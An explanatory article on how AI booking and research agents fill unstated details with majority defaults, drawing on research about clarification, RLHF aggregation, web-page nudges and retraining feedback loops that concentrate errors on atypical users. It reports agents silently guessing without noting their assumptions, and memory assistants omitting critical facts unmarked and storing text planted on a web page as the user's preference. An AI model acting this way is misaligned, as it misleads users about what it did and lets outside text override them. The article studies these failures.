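# Who bears the errors when AI agents fill gaps with majority defaults

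## What does an agent do when an instruction leaves something out?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person, such as booking a hotel, buying groceries or sending an email. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. People leave much unsaid when they give an agent a task, and the agent has to fill in the missing details before it can act. It often fills them in with what most people would want. That guess is right for most users and wrong for a minority, who must notice and correct the mistake or live with it.

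Chatbots guess too, but they only produce text. The Associated Press explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that a chatbot can help draft an email, whereas an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a likely reply and send it. A user can usually correct a chatbot's wrong guess by asking another question, but an agent that guesses wrong when making a booking can lose the user's deposit.

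Agents of this kind came into wide use in 2026. Meta launched one, Muse, in September. It can send email, book travel, fill out web forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, as Global News reported in *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Shopping is the most common use, at an average of $200 per purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. OpenAI launched its rival agents, called Dots, in September too, and has since extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide. Users can ask for restaurant tables, groceries and takeaway dinners, among other things, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Both companies say their agents ask for the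 user's approval before buying anything.

### What counts as a gap

An underspecified instruction leaves open something the agent must settle to act. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a request whose words, together with the available context, do not pick out a single course of action. Whether an instruction is underspecified therefore depends partly on what the agent can look up. For example, "Book the usual place" is enough if the agent can find the place in last year's receipts.

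In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues define a request as underspecified if, given what the user typed, there is some probability of each of two or more things the user could want. They used a language model to sort 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It classified more than 23% as missing information so important that a good answer was difficult without it. Many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting, and the researchers suspect that novices leave out more.

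According to *Position* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026), users leave things out because spelling out a goal takes effort, because they tend to overrate what a model can infer, and because much of what they want is hard to put into words. One traveller whom Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) had a sense of the hotels she liked but could not turn it into keywords. Jo and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which the user has not yet formed an intention and the agent has nothing to recover. For example, a family has a definite size that an agent can get wrong, but it may not have a budget until somebody has looked at prices.

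### The four options

When an instruction leaves something out, the agent can ask the user, guess silently, guess and tell the user what it assumed (for instance, two adults and two children), or decline to act. Declining is sometimes correct. In 12% of the test situations in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, no option within the budget meets the user's requirement, so the agent should book nothing and say why.

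The clearest figures on which option agents take come from research assistants, agents that search the web and write long reports. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of them, the final wording contained information missing from the first. The researchers had most often left out the scope of the question, such as the period, place or population (45% of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). The team then removed the same sorts of information from questions in three existing tests and gave three agents both the original and edited questions.

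The agents mostly guessed without saying so. On the ResearchQA test questions with the most information removed, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6%, and gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing in the remaining 74.3%. The two smaller agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, gave no sign of noticing in 87.2% and 92.8% of runs. Behavior varied with the material, however, and on another test DR Tulu stated an assumption in about half its runs.

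In one of their examples, the full question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil removal. When the researchers deleted the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering what the original question required fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In a second example, they deleted "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a drug for eczema. The agent discussed moderate-to-severe eczema anyway, and its score did not fall. It filled the gap in both cases, but the user wanted something else only in the first. Across the study, the agents' citations supported their claims about as often after the deletions as before, so checking the references would not have shown a reader that the report answered a different question.

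A consumer agent that can message its user during a task, such as booking a hotel room, may well ask more often than an agent writing a report. But the evidence from agents that operate other software is similar to the evidence from report writing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. A model that doesn't ask may still have noticed the gap. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites work in which models often flagged an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answered directly.

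The kind of gap also seems to matter. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents that maintain computer systems. The agents asked more often when an instruction left several possible targets, such as two failed workspaces, but no more often when its purpose was vague or when a mistake could do wide damage. The study's explanation is that an agent can form a clear question about a missing target because it can see the candidates. If booking agents behave similarly, one might ask which of two hotels called the Grand the user means but never ask whether anyone in the party has trouble with stairs.

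The companies' rules leave the choice among the options largely to the model's judgement. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) rules for its models' behaviour, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask "as appropriate". Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent for Claude models, rejects "naive instruction-following" in favour of care for people's "deep interests and intentions". An agent that follows either document has to judge what the user would have wanted.

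### A weekend away

Suppose a user types, "Book a weekend away for my family." The request is clear to anyone who knows the family, but an agent that doesn't know them has to settle at least six things before it can pay for a room. *Imputation* is filling in a preference or fact that the user did not state. A *majority default* is a value the agent imputes because it is the most common one in some population. The defaults below illustrate what an agent might choose for an American user, and each is listed with one kind of user for whom it would be wrong.

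| What the agent must settle | Majority default | A user for whom it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as family | Two parents and two young children | A woman who lives with her parents and her brother |
| Beds | One double and two singles | A father travelling with his teenage daughter and his own mother |
| Stairs | No limit, so any floor will do | A family in which one person uses a wheelchair |
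| Food | Any well-reviewed restaurant nearby | A Muslim family that eats only halal food |
| Days of travel | Out on Friday evening, back on Sunday | An observant Jewish family, which does not travel between sunset on Friday and nightfall on Saturday |
| Budget | A mid-priced hotel, with payment in advance | A parent who has $150 for the whole trip |

The users in the right-hand column are *atypical users*, people for whom the majority default is wrong on the matter at hand. The term applies to one question at a time. The wheelchair user may want the Friday departure and the mid-priced hotel that the agent picked, and the father with the unusual sleeping arrangements may have no dietary restrictions.

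Across several defaults, being atypical in at least one respect is normal. If each of the six defaults were right for 80% of users, independently of the others, all six would be right for only about 26% of users (0.8⁶). Real preferences are correlated, so the true figure would differ, but fewer users would fit all six defaults than fit any one of them. A "majority" default can also be wrong for most users, because it may be only the most common value. If 40% of families travelled as a group of four, 35% as a couple and 25% in some other number, a default of four would be wrong for 60% of them.

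Even the words a user does supply can be vague. In Sun and colleagues' interviews from the summer of 2024, travellers tried two planning tools, Google's Gemini and Tripadvisor. One chose "nature" as an interest and suspected that the tool included beaches, which he did not consider nature. A mother who asked for short trails received cycling routes. The researchers also interviewed human travel agents, who asked clients what they meant by vague words. If a client liked hiking, one agent would ask whether that meant easy walks, paved paths or dirt tracks through the mountains.

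When the agent acts on an imputed value without telling the user, the value is a *silent default*. The approval step in Muse and Dots gives the user a chance to catch some silent defaults before any money is spent, and how many depends on what the user sees at that step. A confirmation that shows the dates, the price and the hotel's name exposes the agent's guesses about dates and budget, but doesn't show that the room is on the third floor of a building without a lift.

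In *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, the reporter Wright (2026) asked Muse for a reasonably priced restaurant in Manhattan, liked the look of the first suggestion and told the agent to book it. Wright opened the menu only afterwards and found that the prices were well above the requested range. Strictly, the agent failed to follow an instruction, since Wright had asked for a budget range. But Wright had approved the restaurant without noticing the error.

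### Majority defaults and stereotypes

A majority default assumes the user is like most people, while a stereotype assumes the user is like other members of a particular group. The two are easy to confuse when the default is wrong, because both give the user something that suits other people.

Suppose the agent has to choose a restaurant for the family weekend. If it picks a steakhouse because most families in its data eat meat, it has used a majority default, and a vegetarian family bears the error. If it instead sees the surname Patel on the account, assumes the family is Hindu and picks a vegetarian restaurant, it has used a stereotype, and a Patel family that wanted steak bears the error. In the notation used earlier, with v for the value the agent has to fill in, the majority default is the v that maximizes P(v | q), and the stereotype is the v that maximizes P(v | q, g), where g is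 the group to which the agent has assigned the user.

So the two mistakes affect different people. An agent can apply a majority default without knowing anything about the user, but to stereotype, it has to guess who the user is from a name, an accent or a postcode. An agent that never stereotypes could therefore still book the wheelchair user a room up three flights of stairs.

### Whose majority?

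A value is only ever the most common one among some set of people. That set is the *reference population*: the people whose habits decide what counts as common. For an AI agent it could be the authors of the text from which the model learned. It could also be the paid annotators who rate a model's answers during training, and Herlihy and colleagues warn that annotators' preferences may not represent those of the users. If the agent learns from past bookings, the reference population is its existing customers, and the National Law Review describes adoption of consumer agents as concentrated among higher-income, highly educated and white-collar people. (Why agents lean towards the common answer at all, whichever population supplies it, is a separate matter.)

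Whether a user is typical depends on the population the agent compares them with, so even a group of hundreds of millions can be an exception to the agent's rule. Most people in Jakarta are Muslim, and a family there that eats only halal food is typical. If the agent's idea of a family dinner comes from American restaurant reviews, it will treat the same family as having a special dietary requirement. In Egypt the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday, so an agent that books a family in Cairo a trip from Friday evening to Sunday starts the trip when half the weekend is over and ends it on a working day.

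A narrower reference population helps with this but brings the agent closer to stereotyping. Choosing halal restaurants for everyone in Jakarta is a majority default with a local reference population, and a Christian family in the city could fairly call it a stereotype of Indonesians. No sharp line separates majority defaults from stereotypes. In practice, much depends on which population the developer had available when building the agent. Meta describes Muse as built for "billions of people worldwide", and released it first in the United States.

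## Why do the agent's guesses settle on the most common answer?

When agents don't know how many beds a family needs, they tend to make the same guess for every user, usually a popular one. This is partly because of how developers score and train the underlying models, and partly because websites often preselect an option.

### Scoring by accuracy

Suppose 60% of users need two beds, 30% need three and 10% need six, and the agent cannot tell who needs what. If it is scored on the share of guesses that are right, its best policy is to book two beds every time, which is right for 60% of users. An agent that guessed two, three and six beds at random in those same proportions would be right for only 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

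The two policies also divide the errors differently. Always booking two beds puts every error on the 40% of families who need more. Guessing in proportion gives the wrong number of beds to 40% of the two-bed families, 70% of the three-bed families and 90% of the six-bed families. The larger families do somewhat better, but the overall error rate rises from 40% to 54%. A developer who looks only at the overall rate will prefer the agent that always books two.

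Other scoring rules lead to other guesses. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best guess is the mean, and if it is the size of the error, the best guess is the median, as the lecture notes *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) set out. In the example the mean is 2.7 beds, so an agent that had to book a whole number would book three. The few six-bed families pull the guess upwards because missing by four beds is penalised sixteen times as much as missing by one. The median is two, the same as the most common value, as always happens when more than half of users need the same number. If 40% of users needed two beds, 35% three and 25% six, the most common value would still be two, but the median would be three and the mean 3.35. The scoring rule matters less when a distribution is symmetric with a single peak because, as *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009)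 notes, the mean, median and most common value then coincide.

Many gaps, however, have no mean or median. An agent can't average a halal restaurant and a steakhouse, so its guess has to be scored on whether it was right or on a judgement of how bad each mistake is. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proved that naming the most probable category is the best policy in general only if every mistake is equally bad. Suppose that booking an upstairs room for someone who can't climb stairs is 19 times as bad as booking a step-free room for someone who didn't need it. The agent should then book the step-free room whenever the chance that the user needs it is at least 5%. If it were scored on accuracy alone, it would book the upstairs room until that chance reached 50%.

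Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and the usual score for this is best when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A model that had learned the bed example perfectly would answer "two" 60% of the time. Models that developers have trained further to follow instructions behave differently. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave such a model a target distribution and asked it for an answer 200 times. Across the six targets that spread the probability over more than one answer, the model gave its most common answer 98.7% of the time on average. When the researchers swapped the weights of two answers, the model switched to the answer that now had more weight and kept giving that instead.

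The same researchers had the model answer 20 real opinion-survey questions in the role of various people, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57 of 100 combinations, it gave the same answer every time. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found a related pattern when models stood in for survey respondents. Options that a moderate share of real people had chosen fell towards zero in the models' answers, while the models chose the most salient options too often. A preference held by 30% of users may therefore hardly appear in a model's guesses.

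The answer models settle on isn't always the most frequent word. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. In 28 categories, one answer, such as Toyota (94%) or basil (93%), made up at least 80% of replies. But the favourite was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had answered in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have had an average share of 12% rather than 63%. This rules out the simplest account, in which a model repeats whichever word it has seen most often. Models may still give the answer most people would give, because word frequency is a poor measure of what people would say if asked to name a herb. A popular answer also may not be popular everywhere, since models' default responses tend to fit Western users best.

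### Training on pooled ratings

After the first stage, developers usually train a model on human judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developer then fits a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a single score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often annotators prefer one answer to the other. The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts that annotators prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

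The reward model is given the request and the answers, but not who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*, which covers anything that affects the annotators' judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. If a wheelchair user and a mountaineer disagree about a hotel, the reward model receives two conflicting judgements without the reason they differ.

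Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained this way ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to the alternatives. When the model fits the data best, the win rate it predicts for each answer, averaged over that answer's opponents, must equal the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score also ranks them by their real average win rate, which is their Borda count.

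*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. All five people prefer red to green and two prefer red to blue, so red has 7 wins. Blue has 6, because three people prefer it to each of the other colours, and green has only 2. Red comes first, even though three of the five people rank blue highest.

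*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring a compromise that no group of annotators strongly objects to over an answer with a narrower majority behind it, so the most common first choice doesn't always win. This can help atypical users. If most annotators like the steakhouse best but nearly everyone accepts the pizzeria, the pizzeria may win, and vegetarians will have something to eat. The paper also reports an older complaint that Borda rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

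The compromise doesn't help a minority when there are only two options, because the Borda winner is then the majority's choice. It also doesn't reflect how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80% of the total, and that the information lowers each one's satisfaction by 1 point but raises each remaining customer's by 50. Including it would raise average satisfaction by 9.2 points, but customers would prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

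Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, because a comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not by how much. They add that giving extreme preferences more weight is also risky, since a small group with very strong views could then dictate the answer. They propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, which would at least let a developer see that annotators disagree for some unrecorded reason.

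Later work has qualified and extended the Borda result, whose proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have to generalize from limited data, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple kind can then rank one answer below another even when every annotator preferred the first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy in which a reweighted training objective prevents this failure. Adding many paraphrases of one suggestion to the pool of candidate answers can also change the scores, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

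Developers sometimes remove the disagreement before training starts. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce the annotators' votes on each pair to a single label by majority vote. The reward model then gets the same label whether the vote was 51–49 or unanimous. The designers of Housekeep, a test for tidying robots, also used majority vote to combine people's views on where household objects belong.

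Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared the highest average benefit a model could give users with the average it gives when a developer trains it for a "mythical user", the single imaginary person whose tastes best explain everyone's votes. In the worst case, the ratio between the two depends on β, which measures how reliably people vote for the option they prefer. When β is large, the best average can be at least about β times what this standard method delivers, even with no limit on how far training may move the model. Training directly on the win rates, without first turning them into scores, keeps the worst-case ratio to about β/2, and no method can do better if each person supplies one comparison. These ratios are worst cases over every conceivable population, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

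The last step of training can enlarge a modest majority. Developers usually limit how far the language model may drift from its original behaviour, and the looser the limit, the more strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer the first. The formula in Halpern and colleagues' survey implies that when the push has strength 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. At strength 5 the figure is 88%, and at strength 10 it is 98%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no limit, the model would give only the majority's answer. The paper proposes a different limit, designed to make the model give each answer in proportion to the share of annotators who prefer it.

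*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that the outcomes will include "minority erasure", in which training smooths away rare but important preferences. The mathematics makes this plausible, but it describes idealized training. None of these works measures how much of a commercial agent's behaviour comes from pooled ratings.

### Options the website has already ticked

An agent that operates websites also encounters other people's guesses. For example, hotel search forms commonly open with two adults and one room already filled in. If the agent doesn't change those values, it adopts the website's default.

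In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that read and click through web pages as a person would. They adapted an experiment on human shoppers and ran 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, through a simulated online grocery. They told each agent that the user was planning a meal for friends and asked it to select its preferred product from two options in each of six categories, including tomatoes, bread and milk. The agents made 21,600 choices in all.

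A third of the agents saw the products with no cue. Another third found one product in each category already selected, and the rest saw one product marked as having the highest customer satisfaction. In each group, the target was one set of products for half of the agents and the other set for the rest, so without any influence agents should choose the target about 50% of the time. The researchers also ran half of the agents with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off and half with it set to high.

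| What the agent saw | Target chosen, reasoning off | Target chosen, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | About 50% | About 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product marked as highest in customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning made agents less influenced by which product was preselected and slightly more influenced by the customer rating, but models differed widely. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% of the time, no more than chance, with reasoning set to high. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it at least 99% of the time at either setting. According to Halimeh and colleagues, agents also responded more strongly to both cues than the people in the original experiment did.

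The user in this experiment had no stated preference between the two kinds of tomato, so keeping the preselected one was not a mistake. Satisfaction ratings are also informative, and a sensible person shopping for a stranger might well follow them. The experiment therefore can't show how often an agent would leave a preselected "two adults" in place when it knew the family had five people. It is more informative about gaps where the agent doesn't know what the user wants. In those cases, the agents usually took what the website offered, which may not be the majority choice, because a shop may preselect what most customers buy or what earns it the most.

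### Facebook pages, films, books and podcasts

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether agents pull people's choices towards popular options. Its first study used 110 choices from each of 1,000 American Facebook users, who had shared their data with researchers between 2007 and 2012. A choice meant following the page of a musician, brand, newspaper or the like.

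For each user, the researchers formed 50 random pairs from pages the person already followed and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random. They measured distinctiveness by how few people in the data followed the chosen pages. The rapper Eminem had 12,353 followers, and the singer Edith Piaf had 69.

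Both agents tended to pick the better-known pages. Compared with the random picks, distinctiveness fell by d = 0.21 for the generic agent and d = 0.08 for the personalized one, where d is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By the usual conventions, the first effect is small and the second very small. The test was mild, however, because the user had already chosen both pages in every pair, so even the more popular page was one they liked. About 16% of the choices dropped out because an agent, usually the generic one, had failed to name one of the two pages.

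In the second study, 348 participants browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and chose 10 to 15 items from each, for a total of 12,097 choices. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues. The generic agent again knew nothing about the participant, while the personalized agent had a 20-line description drawn from the participant's past ChatGPT conversations.

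When choosing from a whole catalogue, the generic agent made far less distinctive picks than the participants did (d = 2.20), while the personalized agent made more distinctive picks than they did (d = 0.74). The result depended on the kind of information the agent had. For example, when the researchers gave the agent a participant's own list of films and asked for a batch of further films, its picks were slightly less distinctive than the participant's (d = 0.20).

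Personalization also narrowed the range of what each person received. In the first study, the personalized agent reduced the spread of topics among a user's pages by d = 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. In the second, the personalized agent's lists covered about as many genres as the participants' own, but the item descriptions were more alike. The agent may stop suggesting musicals to a user who mostly watches thrillers and occasionally a musical, so a person's choices can be atypical for their own profile.

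A description of the user may not be enough to protect unusual tastes. Matz and colleagues also checked whether the participants with the most unusual choices received the most unusual picks, and for most versions of the personalized agent they did not. The main exception was an agent that had seen the participant's earlier choices in the same catalogue, particularly when it picked a whole batch at once. This check matters because an agent could raise average distinctiveness by recommending obscure documentaries to people who like blockbusters, without helping the people who like obscure documentaries.

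Neither study measured whether people liked what the agents chose, or how a poor choice affected them. People can enjoy a popular film, so less distinctive choices don't necessarily leave them worse off. The studies also don't break down the effect by type of user, and Matz and colleagues leave differences between demographic and cultural groups to future research. The generic agent had no information to tell participants apart, so its picks presumably best suited those with mainstream tastes, but the published averages don't show how poorly they suited everyone else.

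## How are the losses from a wrong guess divided between users?

An agent's accuracy measures how often it guesses right, not how much a wrong guess harms users or which users it harms. Those depend on whether the user notices the mistake, how hard it is to fix, and whether the same people get the wrong guess every time.

### The expected loss

For a group of users g, the expected loss from one default is

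loss = e × [q × c + (1 − q) × h]

Here e is the chance that the default is wrong for someone in the group, and q is the chance that the user notices in time. The *correction cost*, c, is the time, effort or exposure needed to correct the guess, such as explaining a medical condition to a hotel. The *uncorrected harm*, h, is the harm a wrong guess does when nobody catches it. The user loses c if they catch the wrong guess and h if they don't, so the part in brackets is the average loss from a wrong guess.

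Suppose 1,000 users ask an agent to book a hotel, and its default is wrong for 100 of them. Each of these atypical users has a 70% chance of noticing in time to change the booking, which costs $2. An uncaught mistake costs $10. An atypical user's expected loss is therefore 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $10 = $4.40, while a typical user loses nothing. The average loss over all 1,000 users is only $0.44, and the agent's accuracy is 90%.

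The figure of 4.4 is also an average. About 70 of the atypical users catch the mistake and lose 2 each, while the other 30 lose 10 each. Those 30 people are 3% of all users and bear 68% of the total loss (300 out of 440).

The formula assumes that everyone who notices a mistake corrects it. But if c is larger than h, a sensible user will leave the mistake alone and lose h. A company that sees few corrections therefore can't conclude that its guesses were right.

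### Why the same mistake costs some people more

All four quantities can differ between groups. The chance of a wrong guess, e, is probably higher for people whose way of speaking is rare in the training data, because an agent that misreads part of a request has to guess more of what the user wants. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects on many tasks, including translation and question answering.

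The chance of noticing, q, depends on the agent as well as the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined assistants that save notes about their users, such as "keep it brief", and apply them to later questions the user did not have in mind. The assistants left out information critical to the user's decision, usually without any sign of the omission, so the user would have little chance of noticing it. Two of the five models also always saved a line planted on a web page as the user's own preference.

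Correcting a wrong guess may take one user ten seconds and another several minutes, depending on how easily each can use the software. For *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Americans who rarely or never used chatbots. They report that this group can struggle to type and read on a screen, and that long-winded answers can be a barrier for people who speak English as a second language.

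The harm from an uncorrected error varies most obviously between users. A third-floor room without a lift is a nuisance for a family with heavy luggage and unusable for a family with a wheelchair user. Losing a $150 deposit annoys a well-off traveller but ends the holiday for a parent who had $150 for the whole trip.

These differences can compound. Suppose the default is wrong for 10% of people in each of two groups. In the first group, people notice 90% of mistakes, correcting a mistake causes a loss of 1, and an uncaught mistake causes a loss of 5, so the expected loss is 0.14 per person. In the second, people notice half of the mistakes, and the losses are 4 and 20, so the expected loss is 1.2 per person. The second group loses more than eight times as much, but an auditor who compared the agent's accuracy for the two groups would find no difference.

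The formula also shows which improvements would help most. In the hotel example, halving the correction cost would reduce an atypical user's expected loss from 4.4 to 3.7, while raising the chance of noticing the wrong guess from 70% to 90% would reduce it to 2.8.

### Costs that fall on relatives and carers

Someone other than the person who gave the instruction may correct the mistake. Zhou and colleagues' interviewees said they needed support from others to learn new technology. One had been waiting for a younger sister to teach her to use ChatGPT, and another said that nobody had wanted to help. If a daughter corrects a hotel booking that an agent made for her father, he spends almost no time on it, and an estimate based only on his time will omit hers.

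The people who provide such help may also have more arrangements to get right. In an online survey of 230 people, Zhou and colleagues found that those who rarely or never used chatbots were 60% more likely than regular users to name caring for others among their three most important tasks. More than half of the interviewees mentioned domestic work, including the planning it requires. The researchers asked about needs and did not measure how long anyone spent on corrections, so the amount of this hidden work is unknown.

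Sometimes the harm falls on a companion rather than the user. If a son books a weekend away with his mother, who can't climb stairs, she bears the harm, but q is the chance that he notices. A full account would add up the losses of everyone the booking affects.

### Spread and concentrated errors

Suppose an agent makes ten guesses for each of 1,000 users, and each guess is right for 90% of the users. The agent makes 1,000 wrong guesses in total, and the table shows two ways they could be divided among the users.

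| Wrong guesses per user | Users, if the ten matters are independent | Users, if the same people are atypical on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 | 900 |
| One | 387 | 0 |
| Two | 194 | 0 |
| Three | 57 | 0 |
| Four to nine | 13 | 0 |
| Ten | 0 | 100 |

Accuracy is 90% in both cases, and if each wrong guess causes an average loss of 4.4, the total loss is 4,400 in both. When the matters are independent, about 35% of users (0.9¹⁰) are typical on all ten, and most people lose a little. If the same 100 users are always atypical, they lose 44 each and the other 900 lose nothing.

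When errors are spread across users, most people have seen the agent guess wrong and have reason to want it to ask more questions. If the errors all fall on the same tenth of users, the other nine-tenths have never seen a mistake and may reasonably doubt the complaints they hear.

Real agents presumably fall somewhere in between, because one fact about a person can make several defaults wrong. For example, an observant Jewish family may need different travel days as well as different restaurants. The losses would still even out if the agent came to fit these users better, or if they could switch to one that already did.

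### Do the errors even out over time?

A company that retrains its agent on users' behaviour could reinforce its mistakes instead of correcting them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed how in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model, users whom a service treats badly are more likely to leave, and the company then retrains on the users who remain. The number of users from a group in the next round is n × r + b, where n is the group's current number of users, r is the share who stay and b is the number of newcomers.

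Suppose a service has 900 typical users and 100 atypical ones. In each round, 90% of the typical users stay and 90 new ones join, so there are still 900. Only 60% of the atypical users stay and 10 new ones join, so their number falls to 70 after one round and eventually settles at 25. Their share of all users falls from 10% to 2.7%, which raises the default's accuracy from 90% to about 97% even though the agent hasn't improved for anyone.

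Retraining can make this worse because a shrinking group supplies fewer examples, so the model fits it less well and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues found that this can happen even when groups start out equal. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 users began with similarly high accuracy. One group became slightly smaller by chance, training began to favour the other, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

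How much a small majority shifts the best guess depends on how errors are penalized. Suppose half of users want a hotel room at 19°C and half want it at 21°C. If the penalty is the size of the error, every temperature from 19°C to 21°C gives the same average penalty, but one extra user who wants 19°C makes that the best guess. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best guess starts at 20°C and moves gradually as one group outgrows the other. Even then, under one assumption about how quickly unhappy users leave, any small imbalance grows until the guess suits only one group. A majority default behaves like the first case, since one extra user can decide it.

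The team also trained autocomplete systems on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and standard American English, then asked crowd workers to copy out ten tweets in one of the dialects with a system's help. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used these 1,000 responses to simulate what would happen over time. With ordinary training, median satisfaction for African-American English was 3.7 out of 5, and about 70% of users stayed. With a method that gives more weight to the examples a model handles worst, median satisfaction was 4.0 and 85% stayed, while the results for standard English fell only slightly. The departures were simulated, however, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were copying.

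Later researchers have reproduced the effect in other models. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which two groups start with 70% and 30% of users, and repeated retraining leaves only the larger group. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simulation of a platform with 1,000 users split almost evenly between two groups. Users in one group had a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, and users in the other had a 40% chance. Users who received none left, and the mix of current users influenced who replaced them. The population shifted towards the better-served group and stayed there.

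All of these models assume that badly served people leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) tested this for drivers on an online platform by checking whether they kept receiving reviews. Minority drivers were less likely than others to stop receiving them. Among new drivers, minorities were not significantly more likely to quit. Drivers may need the income, so people who use an agent to book holidays might behave differently. But if atypical users do stay, they keep supplying data and bearing the errors.

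Even if no users leave, the data can miss people who never joined. Zhou and colleagues cite survey figures showing that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025, compared with 5% of US online crowdworkers who had never used a chatbot. Developers who recruit crowdworkers to rate answers will therefore get few ratings from non-users, who in Zhou and colleagues' own survey were more often women, rural residents and people without a degree.

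A system can also overlook users who stay. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses recommenders that estimate everyone's tastes from a partly filled table of ratings and keep only the strongest patterns. If the system has few ratings from a minority with very different tastes, it drops that minority's pattern and recommends the majority's favourites instead. The researchers then trained a language model on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list their books, and it mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. In a simulation, those readers got better recommendations when 80% of mainstream readers, who had no problem with their own recommendations, deliberately added niche books to their shelves.

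### Does switching to another agent help?

Switching agents is easy for people who already use AI a lot. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) survey, more than four in five respondents used at least two chat assistants, and more than half used three or more. But switching helps an atypical user only if the next agent makes different mistakes.

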